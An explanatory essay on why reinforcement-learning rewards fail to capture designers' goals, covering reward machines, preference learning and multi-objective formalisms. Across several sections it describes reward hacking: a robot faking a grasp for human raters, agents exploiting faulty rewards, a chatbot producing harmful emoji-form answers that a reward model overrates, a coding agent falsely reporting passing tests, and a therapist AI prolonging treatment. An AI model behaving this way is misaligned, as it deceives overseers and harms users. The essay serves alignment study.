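The designer's error is giving an incomplete reward to an agent that will optimize it without limit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that even a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent optimizes it only weakly. The proof uses a penalty for straying from a set of default policies that are safe but not very useful. Some of these policies must turn out better than others, and a weak preference for the ones the proxy favors then improves on the average. For the power grid, this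 could mean an agent that stays close to the operators' current practice. It would achieve less than a perfectly directed agent, but its designer wouldn't have to foresee every way to reduce the number of outages.

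## What does a richer state repair?

*State augmentation* adds information, such as a memory of past events, to the state that the reward and the policy use. Unlike more careful design, it can shrink the expressivity gap. In the example of the pushed robot, recording the direction of the push closes the gap completely.

### One more fact about the past

The robot that has to keep to one direction needs very little memory. Suppose the state records the robot's position and the direction of its last move. Nine cells and four directions make 36 states, plus one for the start, before the robot has moved. Alice can now give a reward of 1 for a move in the same direction as the last one and 0 for any other move.

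With γ = 0.9, a robot that always moves in the same direction earns nothing for its first move and 1 for each later one, which gives a return of 9 whether it goes up, down, left or right. Pushing against a wall counts as a move. A robot that ever turns earns less. The reward therefore expresses Alice's whole task, including her indifference between directions.

With the larger state, Alice's task becomes a list of allowed actions for each state, as Skalse and Abate's rule requires. Any direction is allowed at the start, and only the direction of the previous move afterwards. The same change works for the pump that should run either by day or by night, but not both. Alice records in the state whether the pump ran in the previous period and rewards it for doing the opposite.

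Each remembered move multiplies the number of states by four. Remembering two moves requires 144 states, and remembering ten requires about 9.4 million. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) describes the same growth for an agent whose actions are delayed, because its state has to include every action that has not yet taken effect. Abel and colleagues study memoryless rewards partly because they doubt that agents can learn from rewards that depend on a long history. Alice should therefore look for the smallest memory that is enough for her task.

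### Reward machines

Many tasks depend on only a few past events. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't received it yet. The robot only needs to remember whether a request is open.

A *reward machine*, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, stores such facts in a small number of internal states. When a relevant event happens, the machine switches to another internal state and outputs a reward. The agent can base its actions on both the machine's internal state and the environment's state.

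Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, use an office of 15 by 11 cells as an example. A robot has to visit the left inner office, then the right inner office, and then return to its starting point. The machine for this task has four internal states:

| Internal state | Event | Reward | Next internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing done | Robot enters the left office | 1 | Left office done |
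| Left office done | Robot enters the right office | 2 | Both offices done |
| Both offices done | Robot reaches the starting point | 10 | Finished |
| Finished | None | 0 | Finished |

All other events leave the internal state unchanged and earn nothing. A robot that enters the right office first gets no reward and still has to visit the left one. A reward defined over cells alone would give the same 10 to a robot that completes the tour and to one that steps off the starting point and straight back.

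The reward is Markov again over pairs of a cell and an internal state, so standard learning algorithms work. There are 165 × 4 = 660 such pairs.

Someone still has to define an ordinary reward machine's events in a *labeling function*, a separate piece of code that signals, for example, that the robot has entered the left office. Krug and Neider's *symbolic* reward machines don't need one, because each switch has a condition on the raw state, such as "x is at least 2 and less than 3". In one version of their method, the agent infers the machine and its conditions from the rewards it receives. On two tasks in the grid version of the office, agents that had to infer the machine still learned the optimal policy.

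Stochastic reward machines handle noisy rewards by outputting a probability distribution instead of a fixed number. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) tests them on an agent that has to find equipment, dig up gold or platinum, and take it to a market where prices vary. Agents using the paper's method for inferring the machine reached the optimal policy faster than agents using either of two alternatives. One alternative, designed for rewards without noise, ran out of time because it kept inferring larger machines to account for the varying prices.

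Both inference methods help the agent learn what to remember, starting from an environment that already gives the right rewards. They don't help Alice decide what those rewards should be, so they don't narrow any design gap.

### Caution that depends on past winnings

Some attitudes to risk also require memory. Skalse and Abate consider a choice between a sure payoff of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble averages 5.5, so an agent that maximizes its average payoff takes it, but Alice might prefer the sure 5. Economists model such caution with a utility function, such as the square root, that rises more slowly as the payoff grows. With the square root, the sure payoff has a utility of √5, or about 2.24, and the gamble has an average utility of ½√11, or about 1.66.

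If the agent makes only this one choice, Alice can use the square roots as rewards. The difficulty arises when payoffs accumulate, because the square root applies to the total. The table shows how much each option adds to the agent's utility:

| Total so far | Sure 5 | Gamble, if it wins | Gamble, on average | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 3.32 | 1.66 | Sure 5 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 1.10 | 0.55 | Gamble |

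The gamble becomes the better choice once the agent has more than 10.125. A reward that ignores the total has to give the sure 5 the same number in both rows. If the state includes the total so far, z, Alice can reward each payoff x with the increase in utility:

$$r = \sqrt{z + x} - \sqrt{z}$$

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the square root of the final total, so the agent maximizes its average utility. (With discounting, the state also has to include the step number.)

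Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward over the original state can achieve this in general. If γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Taking the square root of every return preserves the order of the trajectories, but the result does not have this form. The same argument rules out the logarithm and the other standard utility functions for cautious agents.

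Tree-shaped environments are an exception, because a reward there can transform the return in any way. Only one path leads to each state in such an environment, so the state already records the whole history. The exception is therefore another case of a rich state.

The theorem doesn't measure how much an agent loses without the added state, and the loss can be tiny. Suppose the agent starts with 0 or 20, with equal probability, and then makes the choice once. Its average utility is 3.63 if its choice can depend on the total and 3.62 if it always takes the sure 5, so the expressivity gap is only 0.01. The loss can be much larger under a different attitude to risk. Suppose Alice only wants the total to reach 11, and the agent starts with 0 or 6, again with equal probability. An agent that knows its total gambles from 0 and takes the sure 5 from 6, so it succeeds 75% of the time. An agent that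 doesn't know its total succeeds 50% of the time, whether it always gambles or always takes the sure 5.

An agent whose goal depends only on its final total reward needs to remember only the running total. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that for every policy that uses the full history, there is one that uses only the original state and the running total and reaches the same states and totals with the same probabilities. In each state with a given total, the second policy takes each action as often as the first does on average. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses a similar method called *stock augmentation*, and notes that Bäuerle and Rieder had earlier optimized expected utilities by adding a different quantity to the state.

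Adding one number per goal to the state is also enough when Alice discounts two goals at different rates. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, the second goal's relative weight grows by 10% at every step, so after ten steps it is about 2.6 times its initial value. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) shows that the state can record these weights and leave out the rest of the history.

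### What a full history can express

The square-root reward is a case of Bowling and colleagues' construction, in which each reward is the change in the score of the agent's history so far. If f is the score, with a value of 0 before the first move, a step from history h to a longer history h′ earns

$$r = f(h') - f(h)$$

Without discounting, the rewards in a run add up to the score of the whole run. Conversely, if runs end, any reward over histories adds up to one number per run, and the agent maximizes the expected value of that number. With a full history, Alice can therefore express exactly the objectives that are the expected value of a score on whole runs.

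Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare this class of objectives with 16 other ways to specify a goal. They point out that when there are finitely many trajectories, some score represents Alice's preferences if and only if her preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom is no longer necessary, because the score can depend on the past in any way.

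Some objectives remain out of reach. Subramani and colleagues give the example of a designer who wants a certain trajectory to occur with at least some probability and doesn't care how far the probability exceeds that threshold. Suppose Alice wants the robot to reach its charger in at least half of its runs. If a successful run scores a and a failed run scores b, a robot that succeeds with probability p has an average score of

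$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

This is a straight line in p, so it can't rise to 0.5 and then stay flat. Memory doesn't help, because the objective depends on how often runs succeed, not on what happens within one run. The same limit applies to other objectives that combine several averages non-linearly, such as raising the lower of two average scores.

The charger example is harmless on its own, since a robot that maximizes its chance of success also satisfies Alice. It can create an expressivity gap when increasing the chance of success means sacrificing something else she cares about.

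The rule needs a qualification for tasks that never end. Suppose Alice wants the robot to reach the charger eventually. A robot that heads there with a fixed positive probability at every step, however small, is certain to arrive. If the probability is zero, the robot never arrives, so Alice's evaluation jumps from complete success to complete failure. Subramani and colleagues prove that the value of a policy under a discounted Markov reward, or under a reward machine, always changes continuously with the policy, so neither can reproduce this jump.

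### What the added memory costs

A single remembered number can still take many values. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies agents that copy an expert's attitude to risk by matching how often each total payoff occurs. If every trajectory has a different total, the number of totals grows exponentially with the number of steps. For ten-step trajectories in the nine-cell room, which has 36 position-action pairs, the number could reach about 100 trillion.

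If each step's payoff lies between 0 and 1 and the agent rounds it to the nearest hundredth, the agent has only about 1,000 possible totals to track. A policy that uses these rounded totals can still match the expert's distribution to within 0.1 in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to become another. In one of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, with runs of only three steps, no memoryless policy gets closer than 0.5.

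The number of states also multiplies when a designer combines several history-dependent rewards. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) represents each reward by its own automaton, and the state must include every automaton's internal state. In the office, three automata with four internal states each would make 165 × 4³ = 10,560 combinations.

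An agent usually needs more experience to learn what to do in a larger state space. Reward machines reduce how much more it needs, because the agent can calculate what each step would have earned in every internal state and learn about all of them at once. Raw history has no such structure. When Krug and Neider gave a standard deep-learning agent the last 100 states, which they considered enough for their tasks, it did worse than agents with a reward machine. They add that a longer history would make the network harder to train.

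More memory also gives designers new ways to write the wrong reward. Suppose the designer of the office machine forgets to make it switch when the robot enters the left office. The robot can then step in and out of that office and collect a reward of 1 each time. Over 500 steps it earns about 250 this way, compared with 13 for the complete tour.

One of the machines that Krug and Neider's program inferred contains a harmless version of this error. It gives a reward of 10 for returning to the starting point but then stays in the same internal state. The run ends on that return, so the agent can't collect the reward twice. If someone reused the machine in a task where the run continues, the agent could stay at the starting point and earn 10 at every step.

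### Facts that nobody observes

Suppose the pushed robot has no sensor that registers the push. In the middle cell, its records are identical whichever way the push came, so storing more of them doesn't help. Basing the reward on Alice's own notes about each push wouldn't help either, because the robot would still need a sensor to tell the two kinds of run apart when it chooses a move. Without one, no policy available to it scores above 0.7, so the remaining loss isn't, strictly speaking, an expressivity gap.

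In other cases the agent could do the right thing, but a fake would earn the same reward. In *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* (2019), the AI researcher Alex Turner imagines a reward function that rates each camera image exactly as a wise and moral person would after long reflection. Even this reward can fail, because many different situations produce the same image. A black image might mean that the lights are off or that something terrible has happened. A picture of people dying might be real or a perfect forgery.

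A capable agent that plans far ahead will look for the highest-rated sequence of images, however it can produce them. If the reward counts blue pixels, the agent may look for blue objects, or it may find a way to show itself a solid blue image forever. The designer can't predict which it will do without knowing what the environment allows. For example, the agent might gather the blue blocks in a room until it finds a brush and blue paint, then start painting things blue.

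Turner thinks the argument also holds for rewards that depend on the last several images, unless the number of images is extremely large. Memory can help if an earlier image distinguishes the honest behavior from the fake, for example by showing the agent opening the can of paint. Even a complete history of images doesn't help if both behaviors produce the same images throughout.

Turner exempts environments that the agent can observe completely, as well as methods in which people grade whole sequences of observations. The second exemption seems too generous. The robot that held its claw between the camera and the object learned from people who compared whole video clips, and the trick still fooled them. The robot was able to actually grasp the object, so a reward limited to those images had an expressivity gap.

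### Is a poor state the designer's error?

One could object that every inexpressible task is a design error, because somebody chose the state. If Alice could have recorded the last direction and didn't, she made a mistake, just as the designer did by setting the collision penalty at 10.

The objection holds for the one-direction robot. The robot chooses its own moves, so the last one is very easy to record, and leaving it out was an oversight. But Alice made this mistake in the state, so she can't correct it by changing only the reward. Whether it counts as a design error depends on the permitted form, but she has to add the last direction to the state in either case.

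In other cases the designer has little choice. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* points out that adding the right memory by hand requires complete knowledge of the environment and the reward, and that an agent may come with a fixed set of state variables. The paper proposes algorithms that learn which features to add, but these features can only summarize what the agent has observed. A camera that can't judge depth may be the only one a project can afford. A designer who leaves out a ten-move history because it would require 9.4 million states is making a reasonable trade-off.

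Sometimes the designer could add the missing fact only by first doing much of the agent's work. Skalse and Abate discuss the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". In any one environment, a Markov reward can express this instruction by penalizing every state from which the agent cannot return. But the designer would have to find all those states herself, and they would be different in another environment. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in trivial cases, no single reward function over the given states and actions expresses such an instruction in every environment.

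The objection fails completely when no state would be enough. Alice might want the robot to reach its charger in at least half of its runs and not care how much higher the rate goes. Even if the state records everything about a run, the average score will still be a linear function of the success rate.

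## Does learning the reward from people repair either failure?

*Reward learning* infers a reward function from people's choices, demonstrations or corrections. It suits tasks that are hard to put into a formula, such as walking naturally. Nobody has to write the reward function by hand, so much of the design gap could disappear. Whether the expressivity gap shrinks depends on the learned reward's inputs.

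### From comparisons to numbers

In the most common method, people look at two trajectories and say which they prefer. The designer then fits a *reward model*, usually a neural network, to their answers, using a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If R̂(A) is the sum of the model's rewards along trajectory A, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(A) - \hat R(B))}}$$

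Under the formula, if two trajectories have equal total reward, people choose each one half the time. They choose a trajectory with a one-point lead 73% of the time, and one with a three-point lead 95% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual answers as probable as possible. *SENIOR* (2025), a method for choosing which pairs to show people, states the formula's underlying assumption that the total reward of a segment determines how likely a person is to prefer it.

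Comparisons can repair the self-driving car's weak collision penalty. Suppose people prefer a complete four-kilometer trip to staying parked in 73% of comparisons, and staying parked to a crash halfway in 95%. The model reproduces these rates if the trip scores 1 point more than staying parked and the crash 2.94 points less. With p points per 100 meters and a penalty of c for a collision,

$$40p = 1, \qquad 20p - c = -2.94$$

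which gives p = 0.025 and c = 3.44. The penalty is now 138 times the reward for 100 meters, up from 10 times and well above the required 20.

These numbers measure how consistently people choose, which isn't quite the same as how much they care. If everyone preferred staying parked to crashing, a larger crash penalty would always fit their choices better, so the fitted penalty would keep growing until some other feature of the training stopped it.

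### What the designer still chooses

The designer no longer writes the reward values but still decides what the model takes as input, what kind of feedback people give, and how that feedback relates to reward.

The input to a learned reward determines what form the reward can take, and even in recent work that input is often narrow. For example, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) defines the reward on the current state alone. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) points out that if the model has to estimate the state from incomplete observations, errors in the estimate carry over into the learned reward.

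The form of feedback matters because a choice shows what someone prefers only in comparison with the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who overlooks one pack of peanuts and buys a more expensive one with fewer peanuts and flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer a preference for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

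They also simulated a person who demonstrates a route in a grid with lava. The person considers only routes that end at the goal, and so overlooks one that avoids the lava altogether. The robot assumes that the person considered this route and rejected it. Its policy then earns 0.666 less true reward than it would under the correct assumption, in a task where reaching the goal is worth 2. In the worst case, the person's choice is the worst of all the options the robot assumes they considered, and the robot infers the opposite of the true reward. But most wrong assumptions were harmless. In randomized tests of five kinds of error, the median loss was zero for each. Pairwise comparisons avoid much of this problem because the designer knows which two options the person saw.

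The Bradley-Terry formula also assumes that all the answers come from one consistent scale. Suppose one rater ranks three trajectories A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores reproduces this cycle, and the best fit is a three-way tie. *PrefMoE* (2026) notes that reward models typically treat labels as if they came from one coherent source, although large pools of crowdsourced labels often don't. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) do without scores and train agents directly on preferences, which can express certain goals that a single reward can't.

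### Missing history looks like noise

Suppose Alice can see which way someone pushes her robot into the middle cell, and she compares stepping right with stepping up. The push comes from the left in 70% of runs, so she prefers stepping right in 70% of her comparisons. A reward model that takes only positions and actions as input will score stepping right 0.85 points higher, so the robot always goes right and scores 0.7.

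Learning the reward closes the design gap of 0.4 that Alice's faulty memory caused, but the expressivity gap of 0.3 remains. The fitted model agrees with 70% of her answers and treats the other 30% as random error, although she made no mistakes. A designer who sees such low agreement may blame the people who gave the answers when the problem is the model's input.

The pump that should run in exactly one of two periods is a worse case, because Alice's four comparisons cancel out. The model fits them best by rewarding running and stopping equally, so it predicts 50% for each comparison. More answers would not change this. The model can fit all four comparisons if its input includes whether the pump ran in the previous period.

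### Reward models with memory

A reward model can also learn what to remember. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, gave their models a hidden memory that updates at every step, and tested them on five simulated tasks:

| Task | What the reward depends on besides the current state |
|---|---|
| Timer | The treasure costs a point per step until step 50 and earns a point per step afterwards |
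| Moving | The treasure moves from side to side |
| Key | The treasure is worth nothing until the agent has picked up a key |
| Charger | The treasure is worth more the longer the agent has charged |
| Lunar Lander | After 50 steps on the landing pad, the craft should take off and hover |

The models were trained to predict the reward for each step from whole trajectories, each labeled with its total reward. On the Key task, a model without memory had an average squared error of 7.76 in predicting the total, while the three designs with memory had errors between 0.36 and 0.49. In a simpler test, where the reward depended on the position of a dial that earlier steps had turned, adding memory reduced the error from 5.49 to between 0.11 and 0.43.

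Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards and gave them access to the learned memory. With the best of the three designs, the agents performed nearly as well as those given the true reward and memory, and did better on two tasks. Agents with the true reward but no memory did poorly, because the policy depends on the missing fact as much as the reward does.

These results come from favorable conditions. A formula produced the labels, and an exact total is far more informative than a person's choice between two clips. The researchers also knew beforehand that a memory of two numbers would be enough. When they swapped labels at random to imitate human error, though, the best design usually still did better than the memoryless model with perfect labels until at least 30% of the labels were swapped.

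A model with memory can also learn people's biases. People tend to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end, so a holiday planner trained on star ratings might learn to spend the budget on one spectacular day and a pleasant flight home. Early and colleagues leave open whether an agent should maximize such ratings as they are or correct them first.

A reward machine is easier to inspect than a neural network's memory. In *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020), an agent infers one by trying out chosen sequences of events. In the paper's example, the agent earns 10 for obtaining a treasure map, 25 for hiring a guide, 90 for finding the treasure and 35 for selling it to a jeweler. The jeweler pays a different amount if the agent sells the map instead. Like the other methods for inferring reward machines, this one needs an environment that already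 gives the right rewards. The agent must also be able to restart the environment at will.

### Letting an automaton do the ranking

*RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) replaces the person with an automaton, which resembles a reward machine without the reward values. In one task, an agent has to get a key, open a chest to take a sword, pick up a shield, and only then fight a dragon. The automaton tracks which steps are complete. When two trajectories are compared, the one that completes more steps in the right order ranks higher, and the distance to the next step breaks ties.

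A reward model learns from these rankings, and its input includes the automaton's current state. The reward for reaching the dragon can therefore depend on whether the agent has the sword and shield, as it can with a reward machine. Learning from rankings also means the designer doesn't have to choose a numerical reward for each step.

One version of the method learns the reward once, and the other keeps updating it as the agent improves. In two of four grid worlds, the updating version eventually learned most efficiently. In the other two, both versions were competitive with the alternatives, including a hand-written reward and a reward machine, and often did better.

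Alinejad and colleagues also prove that the learned policy is close to optimal for the true goal. The proof assumes, however, that there is no expressivity gap, so the learned reward can represent the right ranking, and that learning has gone well enough for its totals to be close to the true ones for most trajectories. It also assumes that the automaton's rankings are correct. The designer still has to supply the automaton, and if they forget to include the shield, the reward model will learn to reward fighting without it.

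### Means treated as ends

Even with the right input and careful raters, comparisons can produce a bad reward. Marklund and colleagues show this with three states: a common state, a means and a goal. An agent that tries to leave the common state reaches the means with a small probability, here 1%. It loses 1 point for being there, and can either stay or move on to the goal, which earns 100 points and sends it back to the common state. Policies are ranked by their average reward per step.

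The best policy always tries to move on and earns an average of 0.97 per step. Suppose the reward for the means is 5, a twentieth of the reward for the goal, instead of −1. The agent can then earn 5 per step by staying at the means but only 1.03 by moving on, so it stays there forever. Its average under the true reward is −1, the worst possible. Any reward above 0.99 for the means has this effect.

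| | True reward | Slightly mixed reward | Reward learned from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 5 | 97.1 |
| Goal | 100 | 100 | 99.0 |
| Average if the agent always moves on | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.92 |
| Average if it stays at the means | −1 | 5 | 97.1 |

The last column shows what happens when people look ahead. Someone who compares two short clips may prefer the one that ends at the means, because the goal is now one step away. But the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that choices depend only on rewards within the clips, so the fitted model assigns reward to the means itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way between single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the *value* of each state, up to a constant. The value includes all the reward a person expects later. With longer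 clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

The person in this example understands the task perfectly, and collecting more comparisons would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The true reward is a function of the state, so the expressivity gap is zero. The entire loss is a design gap caused by the assumed link between preference and reward.

Marklund and colleagues cite a case from 2018 in which an agent learned the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback. The agent had to cross a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The damage is greatest when an agent can rarely return to the goal but can stay at a poorly rewarded means to it without limit. The theorem about slight mixing covers only the three-state example, so it is an open question how often this happens in larger environments.

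Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because an agent would gain nothing substantial by staying at the means. Marklund and colleagues report that a 2024 paper by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and others found that the optimal policies also stay the same if the learned reward measures how far each action falls short of the best one. But agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated that measure. A model of choice that accounts for people's expectations would address the cause, but separating ends from means perfectly may be too difficult.

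### When a small average error isn't enough

A reward model can also be right almost everywhere and still lead to a bad policy. Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an *error-regret mismatch*. The error is the average difference between the learned and true rewards on the training data, and the regret is how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one.

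Their example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can take many forms, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 for a harmful answer, and the emoji form makes up one in 100,000 training examples. If the reward model wrongly gives this form 1.1 and everything else the right score, its average error is only 0.000011. But a chatbot that maximizes the learned reward will write harmful answers in the emoji form, because they score higher than refusals.

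A small enough error does give a guarantee. To overtake refusals, the emoji answer has to gain at least 1 point on them. If refusals are more common than one in 100,000, that gain requires an average error of at least 0.00001, so the emoji answer can't overtake them when the error is smaller. Fluri and colleagues prove more generally that if the training data give every state and action some probability, then for any chosen limit on regret, a small enough error keeps the regret below it.

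The average error required for safety shrinks with the probability of the rarest case. Suppose the designer can only get the average error down to 0.001, and there are more than 1,000 forms of harmful answer. At least one form must then have a probability below 0.001, whatever data the designer chooses. Every data distribution is therefore unsafe, because the model can overrate that form without exceeding the permitted error.

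Developers of language models usually add a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Fluri and colleagues prove that the penalty doesn't guarantee safety either, if every prompt has some bad answer that the original model is sufficiently unlikely to give.

These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model is compatible with the data, but not how likely training is to find one. Fluri and colleagues call them weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. The results also assume a fixed set of data. A designer who collects new comparisons of the agent's current behavior would see the emoji answers once they became common, and could correct the reward model.

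The comparison with statistics fits learned rewards better than hand-written ones, because part of a learned reward's design gap comes from limited data, and the right new examples can reduce it.

### Rewards for language models

The Markov limit matters less for language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, describes the usual setup, in which the agent writes a response to a prompt and the reward model gives the complete response one score, usually without discounting. That score can depend on the order of events. For example, suppose Alice wants a tutoring program to ask for the student's guess before it reveals the answer. A score for the whole transcript can express this preference, which a reward based on one sentence at a time can't.

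For reasoning tasks, developers also use *outcome* and *process* reward models. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether the final answer is correct. The textbook notes that this training doesn't capture reasoning errors, so a solution in which two mistakes cancel out gets the same label as a sound one. A process reward model learns from a label for each step. Each label takes into account the prompt and all the previous steps, so this model also has the history.

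Some newer reward models write a critique before they choose between two responses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes models whose training checks only the final choice from those whose training also checks the critique. If training checks only the choice, a model can earn full reward for choosing correctly even when its critique gives a bad reason.

None of these scores can depend on a fact that isn't in the text. Suppose a coding agent reports that all tests pass, but the transcript doesn't include the test log. An honest report and a false one may then be identical, in which case they get the same score. The agent could have run the tests, so this is an expressivity gap, as with the robot that only seemed to grasp an object. Adding the log to the grader's input closes the gap because the grader can then check the claim.

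Later consequences are also missing from the learned reward. Usually, prompts come from a fixed dataset, and a response has no effect on the next prompt. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder whose reward is learned from people's choices between transcripts by professional therapists. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. The learned reward would probably credit the short exercises, but a cured patient would stop coming, and the agent would earn no more reward from them. An agent maximizing reward over many sessions might therefore repeat the short exercises forever. Training on single responses would remove the incentive to keep the patient coming back, but the reward would then not count the cure at all.

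Flawed graders cause a design gap even when the transcript contains all the information they need. If raters can't follow two proofs and choose the tidier one, the reward model learns to score tidiness, and more ratings of the same kind won't correct it. For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the raters with a program that checks the answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for its reasoning model R1. In the last stage of training, it combined these checks with reward models based on preferences, because many general requests have no answer that a program can check.

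## When is a different kind of objective needed?

With more careful design, a richer state or learning from people, the agent still maximizes the average total of the rewards it gets at each step. Some goals don't take that form. Alice may care about two totals and want neither to be low, or she may want the robot to keep open an option that it never uses. Researchers have developed other *objective formalisms*, or mathematical forms for specifying an agent's goal, but each has drawbacks.

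### One pump and two fields

Suppose Alice's pump waters either the north field or the south field at each step. Each field has its own reward function, which gives 1 whenever that field gets water. With γ = 0.9, the two fields' returns sum to 10 over an endless run. Alice wants to maximize the smaller of the two expected returns.

| Policy | North field | South field | Smaller return |
|---|---|---|---|
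| Always north | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Always south | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at each step | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A single reward must assign *a* to watering the north field and *b* to watering the south field. The coin toss then has a value of 5*a* + 5*b*, halfway between 10*a* and 10*b*, so it can tie with the other two policies but never beat both. The expressivity gap is 5.

If the state records which field got water last, Alice can reward the pump for switching fields. The pump then alternates, the fields get 5.26 and 4.74, and the gap shrinks to 0.26. But Alice had to work out that alternating is a good policy.

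Skalse and Abate prove a general rule. Suppose that Alice has k reward functions and ranks policies by some combination of their expected returns. If any single Markov reward over the same state produces her ranking, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too:

$$R(s,a) = w_1 R_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k R_k(s,a)$$

This is because a policy's value under any Markov reward is a weighted sum of its discounted counts, and so is each of the separate returns. If the single value may depend on the counts only through those returns, it must be a weighted sum of the returns. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar result about groups in 1955. If a group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever each member expects the same utility from both, the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

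Skalse and Abate apply the rule to four ways of combining returns. One reward is enough only in degenerate cases:

| Objective | How it ranks policies | When one reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | By the lowest return | One return is never higher than any of the others, whatever the policy |
| LexMax | By the first return, with later returns used only to break ties | Apart from rewards that treat all policies alike, any two rewards rank policies in the same order or in exactly the opposite order |
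| MaxSat | By the number of returns that reach their thresholds | No threshold separates one policy from another |
| ConSat | By the first return until it reaches a threshold, then by the second | Both rewards rank policies alike, no policy gets above the threshold, or every policy reaches it |

The rule is about ranking all policies correctly, so a single reward may still rank the best policy first. Suppose Alice buys a sprinkler that waters both fields at once and gives each a return of 6. A reward with equal weights ranks the sprinkler first, with 12 points. But a leaky sprinkler that gives each field 4 gets only 8 points, which ranks it below "always north" with 10, although Alice would much prefer the leaky sprinkler. As before, the error matters if training stops at an imperfect policy.

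### Keeping an option open

A *modal* task depends on what the agent could do, as well as on what it does. "Always be able to return to the start" is an example, since a robot can obey it without ever going back. Skalse and Abate define a modal reward function as one that takes the environment's transition function τ as an extra input:

$$R^{\Diamond}(s, a, \tau)$$

For instance, the reward could be 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering any state from which the agent cannot return to the start. The transition function determines which states those are.

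Suppose the middle cell of the nine-cell room is a pit that the robot can enter but not leave. An ordinary reward can express the task by penalizing entry to the middle cell. In another room, where the pit is in a corner, the same reward makes the robot avoid a harmless cell and ignore the pit. An ordinary reward can therefore express such a task in one environment but not in all of them. Skalse and Abate consider the one-environment solution inadequate because the point of reinforcement learning is to let agents work in environments that nobody has mapped.

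A designer might prefer a modal goal to a plain one because a simulator may underestimate how often a robot slips from a risky state into an unsafe one. A robot that has learned to avoid the risky states has a margin for such errors that it would lack if it had learned to avoid only the unsafe ones. Methods for limiting an agent's side effects often have a modal form too.

Skalse and Abate outline a method by which an agent could learn a modal task. The agent learns how well it could return to the start from each state, as if that were its only goal. At the same time, it learns from the ordinary reward multiplied by a factor based on this estimate. The factor is close to 1 where returning is easy and 0 where it is impossible. They leave testing the method to future work.

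The formula works for rewards that are never negative. If Alice uses it with a reward of −1 per step, the penalty disappears in the pit, because the factor there is 0. The robot then receives a smaller total penalty for driving into the pit than for driving to the charger.

### Limits

A *constrained MDP* has one reward to maximize and a limit on the expected total of something else:

$$\text{maximize } J_{\text{reward}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{risk}}(\pi) \le \delta$$

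An objective with a limit on risk suits a designer who can say how much risk is acceptable but not how many minutes a broken robot is worth. Suppose a robot can take a four-minute route with a 10% chance of damage or a ten-minute route with none, and Alice, the designer, allows a 5% chance of damage. The fastest policy within that limit takes the short route in half of the runs and averages seven minutes.

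No penalty for damage has the same effect as the limit. If damage counts as λ extra minutes, the short route counts as 4 + 0.1λ minutes and the long one as 10. The robot always takes the short route when λ is below 60, which breaks the limit, and always takes the long route when λ is above 60. At exactly 60 the routes tie, so mixing them is no better than taking either one. The best time a Markov reward can achieve within the limit is therefore ten minutes, which leaves an expressivity gap of three minutes.

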